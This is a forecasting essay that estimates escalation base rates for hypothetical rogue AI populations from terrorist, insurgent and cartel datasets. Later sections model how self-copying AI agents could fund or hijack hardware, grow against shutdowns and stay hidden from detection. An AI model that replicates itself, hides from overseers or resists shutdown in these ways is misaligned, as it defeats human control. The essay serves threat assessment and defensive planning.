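A group can survive without escalating, so a forecaster also needs to know what became of the groups that lasted. Jones and Libicki followed 648 terrorist groups between 1968 and 2006. At the end of that period, 244 were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning that their members had joined or founded other groups and kept using terrorism. In the remaining 268 cases, the group had ended and most of its members had given up terrorism.

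Jones and Libicki assigned each of the 268 groups a main cause for its ending. In 114 cases (43%), the group turned to politics, sometimes through a peace agreement and sometimes just by giving up violence. In 107 (40%), the police or intelligence services arrested or killed its key members. Another 27 groups (10%) achieved their goals, and military force defeated 20 (7%).

The victory rate depends on the denominator:

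- 27 of the 268 groups whose members stopped using terrorism is 10%.
- 27 of the 404 groups that ended in any way, including by splintering, is 7%.
- 27 of all 648 groups is 4%.

The 10% figure is the share of groups that had won among those whose terrorism had stopped. A forecaster needs the share of all groups formed that go on to win, and 4% is closer to that. It is a little low, because some of the 244 active groups could still win. If they eventually won at the same rate as the 404 that had ended, the overall rate would be 7%. But if Dugan's list of 2,013 groups is more accurate and none of the extra groups won, the 27 victories amount to only 1.3%.

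Even 4% overstates the danger to states, because "victory" covers much more than taking power. Most of the groups that won had limited goals, such as a policy change or control of some territory, and no group that sought a social revolution or an empire achieved it. Jones and Libicki also found that terrorism rarely caused the victory. For instance, several groups that had fought for an independent Armenia disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed, which they had done nothing to bring about.

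Other outcome categories understate how dangerous a group became. The FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement in El Salvador, captured parts of the capital in 1989, had more than 12,000 fighters by 1992 and controlled a third of the country. It then signed a peace agreement and became a political party, so Jones and Libicki code it under politics, along with a French group that carried out a few attacks over the Gulf War and then returned to peaceful activism. Anyone worried about threats to states would want to count the FMLN as an escalation.

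Assigning a single main cause also took some judgement. Jones and Libicki use the losses of al-Qaeda in Iraq in Anbar province as their example of what military force can do, yet they write that the American military "largely played a background role". Al-Qaeda had murdered many of the tribal leaders' relatives, and the leaders urged their followers to join the police. The police force in Ramadi doubled to 8,000 by December 2006. Many of the recruits were former insurgents who knew al-Qaeda's members personally. Attacks fell steeply in most of the province, but the group did not end, and its successor, the Islamic State, captured Mosul in 2014.

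### How many groups reached civil war

Jones and Libicki identified 84 of their 648 groups, or 13%, as taking part in an insurgency. This is the most useful number in the monograph for forecasting escalation, though it gets little attention. They defined an insurgency as a conflict in which a group tried to overthrow a government or secede, more than 1,000 people died in total, and more than 100 died on each side.

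This 13% is a rough estimate of how often terrorist groups escalate to civil war, and there are three reasons to think it is too high. First, some of the 84 groups began as insurgent movements and were listed because they also used terrorism, so they did not grow out of small terrorist groups. Second, the 1,000 deaths are counted across the whole war, so a minor group fighting beside larger ones could qualify without killing many people itself. Third, the denominator again comes from a shorter list of groups. Dividing 84 by Dugan's 2,013 groups instead gives about 4%.

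Groups that reached this stage were hard to get rid of:

| Outcome by 2006 | Groups in an insurgency | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 42 | 202 |
| Politics | 18 | 96 |
| Victory | 10 | 17 |
| Military force | 8 | 12 |
| Splintering | 4 | 132 |
| Policing | 2 | 105 |
| Total | 84 | 564 |

Policing ended 105 of the smaller conflicts but only two of the insurgencies, because well-armed insurgents tend to outmatch the police. Ten of the 84 insurgent groups won, or 12% of the total and 24% of the 42 that had ended. Among the other groups, 3% won.

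Groups that did not fight in an insurgency account for 17 of the 27 victories because there were so many more of them. Only 10 of the 648 groups, or 1.5%, both fought in an insurgency and won. Using the overall victory rate of 4% as the rate at which terrorist groups defeat states would therefore overstate it by a factor of nearly three.

### What size predicts

In Jones and Libicki's data, winning groups differed from losing groups most clearly in size. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25% of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. The police almost never ended a group with more than 1,000 members.

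A forecaster would misuse this result by giving a rogue AI population of 100,000 copies a 25% chance of victory just because it has more "members" than most of the largest armed groups. One problem is the small sample. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and only 30 had more than 10,000. If the rate was calculated from all 30, it implies about eight victories, and the 95% confidence interval for eight out of 30 runs from roughly 14% to 44%.

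A bigger problem is that Jones and Libicki recorded each group's size at its peak, which nobody knows when the group forms. Groups that last longer have more time to grow, so large size may be a result of longevity as much as a cause of it, as Jones and Libicki acknowledge. A group may also attract members because it is about to win. And a human group with 10,000 members usually has money, weapons and sympathisers as well, which 10,000 running copies of a program may lack.

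The monograph's statistical analysis has a further weakness. It gives each group a score for success:

- the square root of the number of years it lasted, doubled (up to a maximum of 10) if it was still active;
- plus 10 points if it won, or 2 points if it ended through politics or splintering.

The score combines survival with victory. A group that the police broke up after nine years scores 3, one that won after nine years scores 13, and one that had been active for 25 years but was nowhere near winning scores 10. Peak size alone explained 32% of the variation in these scores, and adding income, political freedom, ideology and breadth of goals raised this only to 34%. We can't tell from the 32% whether size predicts survival, victory or both.

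### Other estimates of success

Two other studies of terrorism found similar success rates. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations, and found that they achieved 7% of their combined 42 policy objectives. That figure is a share of objectives, not of groups. The groups were prominent enough to attract the State Department's attention, which should make them more successful than average. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) followed 457 groups and found that about 5% achieved their aims.

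Abrahms argued that groups fail when they mainly attack civilians, because the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy their society and sees no point in concessions. Jones and Libicki think the breadth of a group's goals matters more. The two explanations are hard to separate if the groups with the broadest goals are also the most willing to kill civilians.

Newer counts have made the denominator larger. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) uses GTD records of 3,178 organisations up to 2017, 741 more than Miller found up to 2013, although different data-cleaning rules may account for part of the increase. The paper counts an attack as a success if at least one person was killed. Many groups meet that standard, but it is far too low for forecasting threats to states.

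None of the 45 religious groups that ended in Jones and Libicki's data had won, and they concluded that al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government was "close to zero". Al-Qaeda has overthrown none, but two other religious groups have since won. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, led the capture of Damascus in 2024. Zero victories in 45 cases was weak evidence for a rate of zero. If each group had a 5% chance of winning, independently of the others, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the 45 won. A forecaster who finds that no group of some kind has ever escalated should remember how few cases there were.

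### Insurgencies and changing eras

Insurgents win far more often than terrorists. In *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined 89 insurgencies since the Second World War. Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were ongoing. Insurgents won 36% of the conflicts that had ended and 29% of all 89.

These rates cover only insurgencies that had already reached civil war. A forecaster who applied 36% to a newly formed rogue AI population would be assuming it had already grown, through fighting, to the size of the FMLN. Connable and Libicki also count conflicts rather than groups. Several of these conflicts involved more than one rebel group, so a single rebel victory could coincide with the failure of several groups on the same side.

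The rates have also changed over time. *Rage Against the Machines* (Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won roughly 80% of those before the First World War and about 40% of those afterwards. Many of the rest were draws, so insurgents won fewer than 60% of the later conflicts. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline in government victories to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies gathered supplies locally and had to deal with the inhabitants, while modern armies travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. Foreign aid to rebels and the end of the European empires are competing explanations.

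Whatever the cause, the change shows how much a base rate can depend on the period. Someone forecasting in 1900 from the previous century's record would have expected governments to win about four times in five, and would have been badly wrong about the next century. AI could change the balance again, in favor of either side.

The start date of a dataset can have a similar effect. Jones and Libicki's list of famous terrorist victories consists of the Irgun in Palestine, EOKA in Cyprus and the FLN in Algeria. All three campaigns ended before 1968, so the 4% excludes them. All three groups also fought colonial powers, which could withdraw from the territory. A government facing a rogue AI population in its own country can't withdraw, so the rates since 1968 are a better guide than a longer series that includes decolonisation.

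### Criminal organisations

Criminal organisations may be the closest match to rogue AI populations that want money, but their records are the poorest. No widely used global dataset follows criminal groups from founding to end, as the eight datasets do for terrorist groups. Jones and Libicki's definition of terrorism requires a political motive. Phillips points out that the GTD does include some drug traffickers, among them the Medellín, Cali and Gulf cartels. But a cartel's first and last recorded attacks are a poor guide to how long it operated, because a successful trafficker may go years without carrying out a bombing.

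The remaining evidence on criminal organisations is mostly case histories, which favour groups that lasted. Historians have little reason to write about a burglary ring that broke up after three months. They write about groups like the Sicilian Mafia, which dates from the nineteenth century and still exists, and the Medellín cartel, which lasted from the 1970s until 1993, when the police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar. The Mafia's survival does not show that criminal organisations usually last longer than terrorist groups, and there is no reliable first-year failure rate to use instead.

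There is no reliable rate of state capture either, though it must be very low, because criminal organisations seldom want to run a state. Governing is expensive and exposes leaders who would rather stay hidden. Smugglers need working ports, roads and banks, which others currently pay for. They also profit from prohibition, because drugs would sell for much less if they were legal. Bribing or threatening a few officials costs less than replacing the government and attracts less attention from the army.

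Criminals can still seriously harm a state while pursuing these limited aims. The Medellín cartel murdered judges and politicians and planted bombs to stop Colombia from extraditing traffickers to the United States, and the 1991 constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens. In Haiti, an alliance of gangs attacked the main international airport in early 2024 and kept it closed for more than two months, and the prime minister resigned. The airport closure would pass the thirty-day test proposed earlier for rogue AI. A forecaster who counts only seizures of power would record no escalation in either country.

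Crime and insurgency also overlap more than the datasets suggest. According to Jones and Libicki, al-Qaeda in Iraq diverted subsidised fuel from one town to Jordan and Syria, making about $10,000 per shipment. A rogue AI population could likewise start by stealing to pay for computing power and end up in conflict with a government that tried to stop it.

### The rates side by side

The table below lists the main rates. Only the rows that start from all recorded groups apply to a newly formed population, because the others cover only groups that had already survived, grown or reached civil war.

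| Class | Outcome | Period | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist groups (Phillips) | Lasted a year or less | 1968–2013 | All groups in each of eight datasets | 25–74% |
| Terrorist groups that survived their first year (Phillips) | Ended before their tenth year | 1968–2007 | First-year survivors in four datasets | 35–78% |
| Terrorist groups (Jones and Libicki) | Took part in an insurgency | 1968–2006 | 648 groups | 13% |
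| Terrorist groups (Jones and Libicki) | Achieved their goals | 1968–2006 | 648 groups | 4% |
| Terrorist groups (Jones and Libicki) | Took part in an insurgency and achieved their goals | 1968–2006 | 648 groups | 1.5% |
| Terrorist groups that ended without splintering (Jones and Libicki) | Achieved their goals | 1968–2006 | 268 groups | 10% |
| Terrorist groups with over 10,000 members at their peak (Jones and Libicki) | Achieved their goals | 1968–2006 | At most 30 groups | Over 25% |
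| Terrorist groups (Cronin) | Achieved their aims | Since 1968 | 457 groups | About 5% |
| Designated terrorist organisations (Abrahms) | Achieved a policy objective | Groups designated as of the early 2000s | 42 objectives of 28 groups | 7% |
| Insurgencies (Connable and Libicki) | Insurgents won | Since 1945 | 73 ended conflicts | 36% |
| Insurgencies (Lyall and Wilson) | Government won | 1800 to the First World War | Insurgencies in that period | About 80% |
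| Insurgencies (Lyall and Wilson) | Government won | First World War to 2005 | Insurgencies in that period | About 40% |
| Criminal organisations | Seized the state | None | No reliable count | Unknown, probably very low |

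## Correcting for groups that failed before they were recorded

All the rates so far are shares of recorded groups. A group that fell apart after one ambush in a district with no reporters may be in none of the datasets. Survivorship bias is the error of estimating from cases that lasted or succeeded because the others left no record. Here it makes escalation look more common than it was, because nearly every group that fought a civil war left a record and many of the groups that failed did not.

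Measuring the bias requires finding the missing groups. Janet Lewis, whose definition of a viable rebel group appeared earlier, did this for Uganda.

### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), studied every rebel group she could find that had formed in Uganda since Yoweri Museveni took power in 1986. Uganda has a blanket amnesty for former rebels who renounce violence, so those still alive can talk openly about groups that lasted only weeks. Larson and Lewis describe the method in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (2014). Over about 14 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2011, Lewis combined the papers of Uganda's Amnesty Commission with interviews of former rebels, military intelligence officers, government officials and civilians from the conflict zones. *Initiating Insurgency*, a poster from early in the project, reports more than 230 interviews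 and lists another source, a complete set of Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

A group went on the list if it had a command structure and had attacked the state or explicitly planned to. Sixteen groups qualified, and all of them wanted to take over the central government. They had few people and few guns, but Museveni had started his own successful rebellion with 26 men, and most of the former leaders said they had thought they could win too.

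Lewis counted a group as viable if it kept a base in Uganda for three months with at least 100 troops. Four groups met this standard: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other twelve never held a base in the country for more than a month or two before the army destroyed them or drove them over a border.

Only seven of the sixteen groups appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset, which requires 25 battle deaths in a year. Correlates of War, a widely used dataset with a threshold of 1,000, includes only the LRA and dates that conflict from 1993, five years after the group formed. Lewis found 189 quantitative articles on the subject in ten leading journals from 2003 to 2019, and 147 of them relied on one of four datasets, none of which tries to cover the early stages of a conflict.

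The share of Ugandan rebel groups that became viable depends heavily on which of the three lists a forecaster uses. It is 100% in Correlates of War, which records only one group. It is 57% in UCDP/PRIO, if the seven groups there include all four viable ones, and 25% on Lewis's full list.

Groups also don't always pass through the stages in order. Only four groups became viable, so at least three of the seven reached 25 battle deaths in a year without ever holding a base for three months. A group can therefore meet a conflict dataset's threshold for deaths while it is still close to collapse.

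### How far 4 in 16 can be trusted

Four of Lewis's sixteen groups became viable. If we treat the sixteen as a sample of new rebel groups in countries like Uganda, the 95% confidence interval for the share that become viable is roughly 10% to 49%.

Even that range assumes the groups' fates were independent, which they weren't. They all faced the same government, and the Allied Democratic Forces grew out of the remnants of several small groups that the army had beaten. One could count that history as several failures followed by a success, or as a single rebellion that succeeded after a bad start.

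The rate also varied from place to place. In Lewis's account, even a weak army can destroy a new group once it knows where the group is, so the group's survival depends on whether local people keep quiet. They keep quiet more reliably where most of them are related. Larson and Lewis measured the ethnic diversity of the areas where groups started, using an index that is 0 when everyone belongs to one ethnic group and approaches 1 as diversity increases. The average was 0.20 for groups that became viable and 0.47 for those that failed.

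In *Kinship and insurgency*, a report on a 2020 talk by Lewis, Merriman objects that Lewis neglects ideology. One of the two groups she compared most closely was fighting to restore the deposed president Milton Obote, which surely affected what the neighbours thought of it. Sixteen groups are too few to separate the two explanations. Either way, 25% is an average over places where a new group had a fair chance and places where it had very little. It is also an average over time, and by 2020, according to Merriman, Museveni had a security representative in every village and no rebel groups were operating in Uganda.

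### The wider region

Lewis also compiled a list of 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Haakon Gjerløw, who reviewed her book, reports that only 32% of them, or about 27, appear in UCDP/PRIO. The problem extends to Latin America. Larson and Lewis cite Timothy Wickham-Crowley, a scholar of the region's guerrilla movements, who wrote that most of those from the 1960s died early and left too few traces for him to study.

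The 32% partly reflects how many groups escalated, so it shouldn't be used as a recording probability, the chance that a group of a given kind appears in a dataset at all. UCDP/PRIO deliberately leaves out groups below 25 battle deaths. If the news media reported every death and every group had announced a name, 32% would be the share of groups that reached that threshold. Some groups probably did reach it without being recorded. Lewis found that new rebel groups often don't have a name yet, and UCDP/PRIO requires one.

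On the regional list, about a third of the new armed groups in central and eastern Africa escalated to 25 battle deaths in a year, and the true share may be somewhat higher. This rough rate is probably too high for the world as a whole because many of the region's states are weak.

### The Armed Groups Dataset

The political scientist Iris Malone built the Armed Groups Dataset to cover groups worldwide from 1970 to 2012, both above and below the usual violence thresholds. Its size has varied between versions by up to a third. Malone counted 1,582 groups in the dissertation that introduced the data, *Insurgency formation and civil war onset* (2019). The *JLD Codebook*, a guide to another dataset, gives 1,202 for the version she published in 2022, and a study from 2024 gives 1,343.

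In that study, *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (2024), Rubin and Malone examine which groups go on to fight civil wars. They analyse 1,274 conflicts, each pairing a group with a government it opposed. The conflicts involve 1,198 different groups, so counting conflicts is nearly the same as counting groups. In 260 conflicts (20.4%), the fighting reached 25 battle deaths in a year, their threshold for civil war. In 78 (6.1%), it reached 1,000.

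These figures are better starting points for forecasting escalation than Jones and Libicki's finding that 13% of terrorist groups were involved in insurgencies. They come from a list that deliberately includes small groups, cover rebels as well as terrorists, and use two explicit thresholds.

Lewis's regional rate is higher than 20.4%, even though she searched for failed groups more thoroughly than is possible for a global dataset, which would tend to lower the rate. Hers is higher because the two lists cover different kinds of groups. The Armed Groups Dataset includes organisations such as the Earth Liberation Front, an environmentalist group that was never going to fight a civil war.

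### Foreign sponsors

Rubin and Malone's main question was whether support from a foreign state turns small groups into civil war combatants. At first sight it does:

| | Reached 25 battle deaths in a year | Did not | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a foreign state sponsor | 169 | 159 | 52% |
| Had no foreign state sponsor | 91 | 855 | 10% |

Sponsors may choose to support groups that were going to escalate anyway. In Uganda, foreign governments gave little or nothing until a group had been fighting for at least two years and had shown it could hurt the army. Sudan did not give the Lord's Resistance Army substantial help until 1994.

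To separate the two explanations, Rubin and Malone built a statistical model that predicts civil war from the features that attract sponsors, such as a political wing or members with combat experience. They then added sponsorship to see whether the predictions improved. They tested the models on conflicts they had held back and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that reached civil war than to a randomly chosen group that did not. Adding sponsorship raised the AUC only from 0.897 to 0.921, and Rubin and Malone conclude that sponsorship has little explanatory value of its own.

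The paper's other test suggests the opposite. Adding sponsorship to the model lowered its deviance, a measure of how badly it fits the data, by about 91, from 782 to 692. Adding a useless variable would lower it by about 1 on average. The paper describes the drop as no significant improvement, which is hard to understand. Sponsorship seems to predict which groups reach civil war better than the paper concludes, though it may not be a cause. The dataset doesn't record whether the sponsor came before the war, and groups that fight long wars have more time to find a sponsor.

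The overall rate of 20.4% is a fairer starting point for a rogue AI forecast than the 10% rate for groups that never had a sponsor. When a population has just formed, a forecaster knows only that it has no sponsor yet, and some states might find a use for it.

### The correction

The Armed Groups Dataset still misses some groups, because researchers can only code groups that someone has written about. The size of the resulting error depends on how much more likely an escalating group is to be recorded than a failed one.

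Suppose that N groups form and a share p of them escalates. Let e be the recording probability of a group that escalates and f that of a group that fails. The dataset will contain about Npe escalating groups and N(1 − p)f failed ones, so the recorded escalation rate r (a rate here, not the correlation for which r stood earlier) is

r = pe / (pe + (1 − p)f).

To undo this, divide the recorded number of each kind by its recording probability, which gives

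p = (r/e) / (r/e + (1 − r)/f).

For example, a dataset of 100 groups might contain 25 that escalated and 75 that failed. If it includes every group that escalated but only 30% of those that failed, the 75 recorded failures imply 250 in total. The true escalation rate is 25 out of 275, or about 9%.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of escalations per failure:

true odds = recorded odds × f/e.

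Only the ratio of the two recording probabilities matters. A dataset still gives the right rate if it misses half of the groups that failed and half of those that didn't.

The next table assumes e = 1. The two right-hand columns apply the correction to Rubin and Malone's counts, treating the 1,014 conflicts that stayed below 25 deaths as the recorded failures.

| Share of failed groups recorded (f) | True rate if the recorded rate is 25% | Armed Groups Dataset, 25 deaths | Armed Groups Dataset, 1,000 deaths |
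|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 14% | 11% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 9% | 7% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

When f is small, halving it roughly halves the answer. But a small f also means that most of the failures are missing, which leaves little data for estimating f.

The correction applies only to lists that miss failures. It doesn't apply to Lewis's 25% for Uganda, which already includes the twelve failures she found. She may have missed others, and four more would lower the rate to 20%. The correction also can't be used on a list that records no failures. In Correlates of War's list for Uganda, r is 100% and f is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

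### Estimating how many failures are missing

The usual way to estimate a recording probability is to compare the dataset with a second, independently compiled list. If the second list has 50 failed groups and the dataset contains 15 of them, f is about 30%. Lewis's list suits this comparison because she relied heavily on interviews and amnesty papers, while most datasets rely on the news. Two lists compiled from newspapers tend to miss the same groups, which makes the estimate of f too high.

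Checking how many of Lewis's 83 groups appear in the Armed Groups Dataset would give a recording probability for one region. Until someone does that, we can make a cruder estimate by comparing Rubin and Malone's data with Young and Dugan's list of terrorist groups, one of the eight lists that Phillips compared. Young and Dugan's list has 2,223 entries for 1970 to 2010, almost the same period as Rubin and Malone's data. Subtracting the 260 groups that reached civil war in Rubin and Malone's data leaves 1,963, compared with Rubin and Malone's 1,014. That suggests an f of about 50%.

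The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Duplicates and invented names inflate Young and Dugan's list, so f may be higher than estimated. But neither list contains groups that nobody reported, which makes f lower. The two lists also cover somewhat different kinds of groups.

An f between 30% and 50% seems a reasonable guess. It would mean that about 7% to 11% of new armed groups reach 25 battle deaths in a year, and about 2% to 3% reach 1,000. The rates would be a little higher if some civil wars also went unrecorded. For example, with e at 80% and f at 30%, the rate for 25 deaths would be about 9% instead of 7%.

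### Rogue AI populations that nobody reports

No rogue AI populations have been confirmed, so there is no recorded rate to correct yet. If some form, the first few public cases will produce a rate, and people will be keen to draw conclusions from it.

Many failures would probably go unreported. A hosting company that closes an account over a stolen credit card has little reason to find out whether the customer was a person. A company can revoke leaked credentials without knowing who or what was using them. A developer that discovers copies of its model on a stranger's server may prefer to handle it quietly. Evidence can also disappear by accident, as the agents' early messages did when OpenAI replaced its software store.

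Only some of these failures belong in the denominator, because counting every contained accident would make escalation look rarer than it is. An agent that got loose for an hour without copying itself never formed a population. Lewis similarly distinguishes failed rebellions from those nobody started, arguing that states with good local intelligence see few rebellions mainly because people there don't try.

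For human groups, we can assume that e is close to 1 because civil wars are hard to miss, but that assumption may not hold for AI. Rebels need secrecy at first, but they eventually have to show themselves because they want to govern. A rogue AI population that wanted only to keep running could pay its bills, attack nobody and stay hidden indefinitely, in which case we would hear only about the careless ones.

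Suppose that 20 populations have been recorded and 4 of them lasted more than a year, a recorded survival rate of 20%. If half of the short-lived populations are recorded but only a tenth of the lasting ones are, the true rate is about 56%. If those two probabilities are swapped, the true rate is about 5%. The probabilities are invented, but nobody has better ones, and the same 20 reports could support either estimate.

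The direction of the bias depends on the outcome being measured. Hidden populations that last for years make the true survival rate higher than the reports suggest. They make the true escalation rate lower, at least for a while, because each has formed but has not threatened a state. Almost everyone would notice if a government lost its power grid for thirty days, although the government might blame human hackers. Quiet control over officials would be much easier to miss.

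Better reporting would mostly reveal failed populations. Developers and hosting companies would have to report every population they shut down, including those that did no harm, and say whether the copies had spread to new hardware and how long they had been running. Uganda's experience suggests that people report more when they won't be punished for it. Lewis could count the failed rebellions there because the people who had taken part no longer had to fear prosecution.

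No reporting rule can reveal populations that nobody has noticed. Someone would have to search for them, for example by checking a random sample of the accounts that rent processors to see whether a person or company is behind each one. If inspectors checked 10,000 accounts and found no rogue copies, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 accounts in 10,000 were hosting any. Among ten million accounts, as many as about 3,000 could still be hosting them, and this limit holds only if the inspectors would recognise a rogue copy when they saw one. Comparing separate lists from hosting companies and the police would not help much either, because a population that is good at hiding from one is probably good at hiding from the other.

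## Adjusting for cheap copying and the absence of recruitment

Every armed group in these datasets had to persuade or force people to join and replace the ones it lost, whereas a rogue AI population can start another copy. A forecaster needs to know how much of a human base rate comes from the difficulty of recruiting, and what would limit a population that doesn't recruit, before applying that rate to AI.

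### How recruitment keeps Mexican cartels going

Mexican cartels have grown despite losing thousands of members a year to killings and arrests. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) tried to explain how in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*. Nobody has a list of cartel members, so they worked backwards from the losses. They took national figures for homicides, missing persons and imprisonments, and assumed that cartel members made up 10% of homicide victims and missing people and 5% of people imprisoned. Then they looked for the membership and recruitment figures that best reproduced those losses from 2012 to 2022.

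The cartels had an estimated 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022. In 2021 they recruited about 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in fights with one another and 5,700 to prison, and grew by about 7,000. Of the 285,000 people who belonged to a cartel at some point in the decade, 18% were dead by the end of it and 20% were in prison.

The paper also claims that the cartels would have collapsed if they had recruited fewer than about 350 to 370 people a week. That threshold looks too high, because the cartels were growing when they recruited 19,300 people a year, or 371 a week. By the paper's figures, about 235 recruits a week would have replaced the members who died or were imprisoned.

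To compare policies, Prieto-Curiel and colleagues projected the model forward to 2027. The changes below are relative to 2022.

| Policy | Cartel members | Weekly cartel deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +26% | +40% |
| Twice as many arrests | +6% | +8% |
| Half as much recruitment | −11% | −25% |

Recruitment matters a lot, but even if it stopped completely, violence would take three years to fall back to its 2012 level. Compared with no change, halving recruitment lowers membership in 2027 by 37 percentage points and doubling arrests lowers it by 20, a ratio of about 1.9. Most of this advantage comes from halving recruitment being the larger intervention. It keeps out about 9,650 people a year, 1.7 times the extra 5,700 removed by doubling arrests. The table therefore doesn't show that preventing one person from joining does more good than arresting one member.

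Later work also casts doubt on the claim in the paper's title. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, pointed out that a government can do both of these things, and that in the paper's own model the two together work better than either alone. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Mexico's current split between security and social spending was nearly optimal. Moving the security money into social programmes would cut recruitment by only about 6% and would end arrests. With an unlimited budget, the best plan in its model greatly increases both kinds of spending.

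Rojas's more serious objection is that the data can't determine how many members the cartels have. We can estimate from the losses roughly how many recruits the cartels needed, but that number is the recruitment rate multiplied by the membership. About 19,000 recruits a year could be 11% of 175,000 members or 22% of 87,500. The choice between them depends largely on the assumed shares of 10% and 5%, which the researchers set by hand. So the estimate of 175,000 is less reliable than its range of 160,000 to 185,000 suggests. The broader finding that cartels survive heavy losses by replacing people is more reliable, because it depends only on the fact that the cartels survived years of losses.

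### The growth equation

The model has one equation for each of 150 cartels. If Cᵢ is the number of members of cartel i and C is the total for all of them, then

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θCᵢ Σⱼ CⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ².

The left-hand side is the cartel's growth rate. The cartel gains recruits in proportion to its size, at the rate ρ. The police arrest a fixed number of people, η, across all the cartels, and each cartel loses its share. The third term is deaths in fights with other cartels, where Sᵢⱼ measures how intensely two cartels fight and θ how deadly the fighting is. The last term represents people who leave as a cartel becomes too large to hold together.

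With only one cartel, there is nobody else to fight and the equation becomes

dC/dt = ρC − η − ωC².

Suppose a cartel recruits half its own number each year (ρ = 0.5), the police arrest 40 members a year, and ω is 0.001. At 100 members, it gains 50 recruits, but 40 members are arrested and 10 leave, so it stays the same size. At 80 members, it gains only 40 and loses about 46, and it shrinks faster each year until it is gone. At 120 members, it grows until it reaches 400, where losses again equal recruitment.

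The cartel therefore has a tipping point at 100 members, above which 40 arrests a year are no longer enough to break it up. Once it has reached 400, the police would have to make more than 62 arrests a year to break it up, or somebody would have to cut the recruitment rate from 50% to less than 40%.

A tipping point like this would help explain why so many new groups fail while the survivors become hard to remove. It depends on the assumption that the police can make only a fixed number of arrests, so each member is safer in a larger cartel. That assumption may be badly wrong for software.

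### Replacing recruits with copies

Copying removes several of the difficulties cartels have in recruiting and replacing members. A new copy doesn't need persuading, and it starts with all the skills of the old one. It won't weigh the danger against a legal wage, as potential recruits do in the 2025 cartel model, so the fate of earlier copies doesn't deter it. A cartel loses years of training when a government kills or imprisons an experienced smuggler, but an AI population loses only what a deleted copy had recently learned and not passed on.

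But every running copy needs hardware, and somebody has to pay for it or steal it. Let n be the number of running copies, and suppose that each earns m dollars a month and costs c dollars a month to run. Starting another copy costs s dollars, for things like deposits and false identities. If the population spends its whole surplus on expansion, then each month it can add new copies at the rate

g = (m − c)/s

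for every copy it already has. Let K be the number of copies that could run on all the hardware within the population's reach, and let δ be the share of copies that defenders shut down each month. The growth equation becomes

dn/dt = gn(1 − n/K) − δn.

The term in brackets slows growth as hardware runs out. The population levels off at K(1 − δ/g) copies if g is greater than δ, and dies out if g is smaller.

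For example, suppose each copy earns $1,000 a month and costs $700 to run, roughly the rent on one processor at a dollar an hour. Starting another copy costs $1,200. Then g is 300/1,200, or 25% a month. If there is enough hardware for 10,000 copies and defenders shut down 5% of them each month, 100 copies will double about every three and a half months at first and level off at 8,000.

That is much faster than a cartel grows and far slower than the 53-minute doubling in Palisade's simulator. The time it takes to copy a file doesn't appear in the equation because, when hardware costs money, the population has to earn that money before it can grow. In the example, a fall in earnings from $1,000 to $750 would reduce g to about 4% a month, and the population would shrink even though copying was as easy as before.

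A rogue AI population's earnings could easily fall. If its copies can earn more from honest work than they cost to run, so can AI agents that companies operate legally, and competition among those companies will push the price of the work down towards the cost of computing. A rogue population also has to pay to stay hidden, so it could be among the first to become unprofitable. Crime would offer better margins, but it would also give victims a reason to look for the culprit, which raises δ.

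If the copies run on hijacked machines, c is close to zero and s is the cost of finding and breaking into one more computer. Growth could then come much closer to the simulator's speed, until the copies had used up the machines that were both poorly defended and powerful enough to run the model. K would be the number of such machines, which might be small for a large model.

This suggests that a new rogue AI population would be less likely than a new armed group to fail for lack of members, and more likely to fail for lack of money or hardware. The records of armed groups don't include the number of failures from each cause, so a forecaster can't simply subtract the ones due to poor recruitment. Even if that were possible, the forecaster would also have to add failures due to lack of hardware, which don't appear in any human record.

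### What happens to attack rates when size is cheap

Growth matters to a government mainly because of what the additional members do. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) used records of 910 organisations from 1968 to 2008 to examine how groups' attacks change as they gain experience. They compared how long organisations waited before attacking again according to how many attacks each had already carried out, instead of by date.

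The wait became much shorter. The median was 124 days after the first attack, 35 days after the twelfth and 21 days after the twenty-fifth. Their statistical model describes the typical wait after attack number k as

Δt ≈ e^μ k^(−β),

where e^μ is roughly the wait after the first attack and β determines how quickly it falls. They estimate β at 1.0, give or take 0.1, which means that a group with twice as many attacks behind it waits about half as long before the next.

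The median wait falls more slowly than a strict inverse relation would predict. That relation would have cut it from 124 days to about 10 by the twelfth attack, but the actual figure was 35. The records can't show waits shorter than a day, which probably explains part of the gap. But selection may make the acceleration look stronger than it was. Only 23% of the organisations carried out more than ten attacks, and groups that were quick from the start were more likely to get that far, so the median could fall even if no group sped up.

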